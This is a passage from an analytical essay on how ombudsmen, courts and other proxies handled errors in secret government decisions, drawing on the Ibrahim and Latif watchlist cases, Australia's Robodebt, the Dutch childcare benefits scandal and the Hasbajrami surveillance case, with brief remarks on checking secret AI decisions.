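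The staff who revoked her visa could have asked the FBI why it was interested in her. One official had a stack of pending revocations, including hers, with almost no information about the reasons for the FBI's interest. Phoning the agent on each case would have taken too long, so the office treated the existence of an investigation as reason enough to revoke. The redress staff who handled complaints also worked from existing records. They sometimes contacted the agency behind a listing, but only to ask for new information that supported it.

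The cause mattered because the central watchlist sends copies of its entries to other databases, and correcting the original does not automatically correct the copies. The judge compared a bad entry to "a bad credit report that will never go away". He therefore ordered the government to search every database for traces of the 2004 form. He also found the redress programme inadequate because its vague letter did not assure Ibrahim that anyone had done this.

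Ibrahim could not have explained the record error herself, because she knew nothing about the form. But she had a motive to keep asking and, once in court, the power to make the agent answer. A later appeals court opinion, reproduced by the U.S. Department of Justice, describes "stubborn opposition" to her requests for evidence at every turn. The engineer might not be able to sue. An appeals court let Ibrahim sue from Malaysia because she had a substantial voluntary connection to the United States, through her years at Stanford and her continuing work with American colleagues.

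Ibrahim also did not get her visa back. The judge privately read the secret evidence behind two later refusals, which were unrelated to the 2004 form, and concluded that it justified them "if accurate". He had no power to overturn a visa refusal on those grounds. Ibrahim never saw this evidence and her lawyers had no clearance to read it, so if it contained an error with an innocent explanation, nobody could have offered that explanation.

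The trial exposed another mistake. Ibrahim's daughter, an American citizen, was due to fly in to testify, but her watchlist record was in a category meant for foreigners. Officials noticed within six minutes that she appeared to be a citizen, but still sent the airline a message headed "possible no board request". She missed her flight. By the time officials corrected the record the next day, the judge wanted an explanation.

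### Latif and the answer that took four years

Ibraheim Mashal, a former US Marine, learned he was on the no-fly list when he tried to board a flight from Illinois to Spokane in 2010. *Secrets and Security* (Koppuzha, 2017) reports that FBI agents told him he could get off the list by becoming an informant. He and twelve others, all American citizens or permanent residents, sued in *Latif v. Holder*. They had complained through the redress programme and received letters that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list.

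The ACLU's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2014) shows that lawyers for the thirteen plaintiffs sent the court the public summary of the *Ibrahim* ruling the day after it was issued. In June 2014 the judge held that the redress process was unconstitutional because it gave people no meaningful way to contest being listed. In October the government told seven of the thirteen, including Mashal, that they were not on the No Fly List. It later confirmed that the other six were on the list and gave them some unclassified reasons.

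The government never told Mashal why it had listed him, so we can't assume that the seven were errors internal reviewers missed. His listing may have rested on a mistaken identity or on a true fact with an innocent explanation, or the FBI may have had a good reason in 2010 that no longer applied in 2014. Reviewers may also have removed some of the seven before the ruling without telling them. Notice ended years of uncertainty for these people, but we can learn little from the case about how accurate the reviewers were.

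Koppuzha points out that the new procedure does not guarantee a hearing. In 2019 a federal appeals court nevertheless held that the procedure was adequate for the plaintiffs still pursuing the case.

### Robodebt and the Ombudsman's report

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their tax records. If someone did not supply their earnings for each fortnight, the software spread their income evenly over the period they had worked for an employer, or over the whole year if the tax record gave no shorter period. Like Michigan's averaging of quarterly wages, this could make people appear to have earned money while they were out of work.

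People noticed quickly because the scheme sent them debt letters. The Commonwealth Ombudsman received 331 complaints between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an answer published by the Parliament of Australia. The acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, investigated and published his findings in April 2017. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes a security guard with irregular shifts who said he had claimed benefits only when he was not working. He had confirmed his annual income figure online because it was correct, without realising that the software would then average it. He complained about the averaging, and the department eventually cut his debt from A$3,777 to nothing.

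The report listed four other examples of reduced debts. Together the five debts came to A$16,211 before anyone checked them properly and A$1,210 afterwards, a fall of 93%. These debts belonged to people who had complained, so we cannot assume that other debts were as badly wrong. But they gave the Ombudsman clear evidence that averaging could greatly overstate a debt.

Glenn still concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. They were accurate only in the sense that the software calculated correctly from an income figure that might be wrong. He treated the problem mainly as one of communication and fairness, and recommended clearer letters, more help with finding old payslips and better support for vulnerable people. He also suggested that the department check a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had never replied.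 A random check could have shown how often averaging overstated a debt.

More fundamentally, the law did not allow the department to establish a debt this way. In March 2017, a month before the report came out, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in favour of someone who had challenged an averaged debt. The tribunal did not publish such rulings and the department did not appeal, so the ruling helped only that person and the scheme continued unchanged. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing significant rulings of this kind and drawing them to senior officials' attention.

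The Ombudsman's office had considered the legal question. The social services department had advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. According to the Royal Commission, a senior official failed to mention this advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff in January 2017. The department later gave the Ombudsman the advice, but falsely explained that the scheme had since changed and withheld the instructions to the lawyers that would have shown this explanation was false. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that the official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, but that there was too little admissible evidence to prosecute her.

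But the deception only partly explains the failure. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that Glenn told the Royal Commission he had still had doubts and should have referred the matter to a tribunal. A draft of his report questioned the scheme's legality, but the final version left those questions out. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission concluded that he should have kept them in, and that the investigation "did more harm than good" because it helped the scheme's defenders deflect criticism.

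This judgement seems harsh on the improvements to the letters and the website, which probably helped some people correct their records. But the department had paused the scheme in January 2017 and resumed it after the report. According to the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission, there were 681,292 reviews from early 2017 onwards, and most of the people targeted came into the scheme in that period. We cannot know whether a critical report would have stopped the scheme, but the government would have found it harder to ignore than one unpublished ruling.

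Madeleine Masterton sued the government in February 2019, and the department wiped her debt before a judge could rule on the averaging method. In a follow-up report that spring, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) welcomed "significant progress" on the 2017 recommendations. Deanna Amato sued a few months later. In September the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law, and in November the government agreed to court orders in Amato's favour. According to the law blog barnoldlaw (2021), the orders declared that averaged tax data could not establish that she owed a debt.

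The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The government's concession came about two and a half years after the Ombudsman's report, although the method was not secret and affected people had raised the problem from the start.

The Royal Commission recommended a legal duty for officials to help the Ombudsman, stronger powers for the office to obtain information, and a log of its communications with departments. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the recommendations on agencies' responses to the Ombudsman are now in force. These changes should make it harder to mislead an ombudsman, but they cannot force an ombudsman to publish any doubts it has.

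### The Dutch ombudsman whom the government ignored

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal began similarly, but the ombudsman sided with the parents. In 2014 the tax authority suspected fraud at a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of families who used it, without first establishing that each family had done anything wrong. Parents objected and sent documents, but often could not find out what was missing, and they waited far longer for an answer than the law allowed.

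The National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, examined the treatment of 232 of these families. In his August 2017 report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("no power play but fair play"), he found that the authority had treated them unfairly and recommended an apology and compensation. An adviser inside the authority had reached a similar conclusion that March, but her memo did not become public until 2020. By August 2017, the parents, the Ombudsman as their proxy, and at least one insider agreed on what had gone wrong.

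The ombudsman could not order a payment, and the families received no compensation until an advisory committee supported them in November 2019. For years, until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court for such cases upheld a harsh rule that parents who could not prove part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole benefit. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The government eventually recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims.

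The 2017 report examined how the authority had handled a group of cases its human fraud team had chosen. The authority also used a risk model to select benefit applications for checking, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator ruled that this and other uses of nationality data were unlawful and discriminatory. A parent who had lost her benefits could suspect that her nationality had counted against her, but only an investigator with access to the authority's systems could confirm it. The regulator was better placed than parents to establish this pattern of error, though it did so long after the harm had begun.

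### Hasbajrami and the late notice

Police arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident of the United States, in September 2011 as he was about to fly to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. The government had told him that it would use surveillance evidence, but it did not reveal until he was in prison that some of this evidence came from warrantless collection under Section 702. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group supporting his case, says the government disclosed this only after its policy of concealing such evidence from defendants became public.

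In February 2013, a year before Hasbajrami got his notice, the Supreme Court had cited notice to criminal defendants as a safeguard in *Clapper*.

The surveillance court had approved the procedures for Section 702 without any defendant there to argue against them. Once Hasbajrami had notice, he could withdraw his guilty plea and challenge the evidence. A judge rejected the challenge, so he pleaded guilty again but kept the right to appeal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), an appeals court held in 2019 that the government could lawfully collect his emails with foreign targets without a warrant. But the court treated searching the stored emails for information about an American as a separate step that also had to be reasonable, much as police who lawfully seize a phone still need a warrant to look through it.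 The court sent the case back to find out what searches the FBI had run.

According to the ACLU, the FBI ran dozens of these searches in 2011. In *U.S. v. Hasbajrami*, a ruling released in January 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York held that such searches normally require a warrant. The government argued for a foreign intelligence exception. The judge replied that the FBI had searched over many months, with no emergency, and had not explained how getting a warrant would have hindered it. Just Security calls this the first ruling to apply a warrant requirement to these searches.

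Hasbajrami gained nothing from it in practice. The judge allowed the evidence because agents in 2011 had followed procedures approved by the surveillance court and could not have known that they needed a warrant. The proxy had failed to stop the searches, and its approval then helped to protect the evidence they produced, much as the Ombudsman's report protected Robodebt.

The courts have not settled whether the searches were unlawful. The surveillance court held in 2024 that they do not need a warrant, and intelligence officials argue that they often search for an American at the start of an inquiry, before they have enough evidence to get a warrant. The appeals court heard the case again on 28 April 2026 and does not appear to have ruled yet. If it upholds the decision, the Congressional Research Service expects the surveillance court's rule to remain in place, although courts in that circuit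 could exclude evidence obtained without a warrant.

The outcome matters even though Section 702 has lapsed, because collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to a calculation cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. A victory for Hasbajrami would not protect the engineer, because the ruling concerns only searches for Americans.

### Comparing the five cases

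| Error type | Case | What affected people raised | What the proxy did | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Ibrahim | She was not a threat and should be able to travel | Removed her from some lists, but did not find the cause or tell her | 8½ years from her complaint to the discovery of the cause |
| Rule, causing record errors | Robodebt | Averaging gave them income they had not earned, and was unlawful | Called the debts accurate on the available information | About 2½ years from the report to the concession |
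| Rule (disputed) | Hasbajrami | The searches needed a warrant | Approved the procedures | Almost 11 years from notice to the published ruling |
| Rule and pattern | Dutch childcare benefits | They had lost their benefits without proof of wrongdoing | Agreed about the unfair treatment and recommended compensation | Over 2 years from the report to the first compensation |
| Unknown | Latif | They had no fair way to contest the ban | Neither confirmed nor denied that they were listed | Over 4 years from the lawsuit to an answer |

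The proxies that failed usually had access to the relevant facts. The agent's form was in the government's files, and the Australian Ombudsman had complaints about averaging and serious doubts about the law. The Dutch ombudsman reached the right conclusion but lacked the power to enforce it. Affected people in these cases contributed more persistence than information, though the Australians also had payslips that the department lacked.

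None of the cases clearly involves a context error, such as a misreading of the engineer's messages to her landlord. This is probably because a lawyer can find a wrong form or an unlawful rule in documents, while only the affected person may know the innocent explanation that would reveal a context error. If so, the cases provide the least evidence about the errors on which affected people probably have the greatest advantage over a proxy.

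Five cases are also too few to estimate how often proxies fail, and they are not a random sample. We know about them because somebody sued, complained or held an inquiry. The sample would miss a case in which an inspector corrected a watchlist entry without publicity, which makes proxies look worse than they are. It would also miss a case in which nobody found the error, which makes both proxies and affected people look better than they are.

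Applying the cases to AI requires further caution. Ibrahim's lawyers could ask the agent which boxes he had ticked and why. They could not question a vetting model this way, although they could rerun it thousands of times if they had a saved copy and its inputs. Averaging was a simple rule that a benefits claimant could understand and object to, whereas someone refused by a large neural network might know the result was wrong without being able to identify a rule to challenge.

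No published study appears to measure a proxy's catch rate for secret AI decisions. The tests with planted faults and the rough estimate for the American insurance auditors come closest, but neither covers secret decisions about real people.

The US government could start with its existing watchlist records. The Government Accountability Office's figures include 97 Americans whose complaints led to a removal or a lower watchlist status. The government could check how many of them had already passed a regular internal review, and whether the reason for the later change was already in the file. Not every change would count as something the review missed, because some of these people's circumstances will have changed in the meantime.
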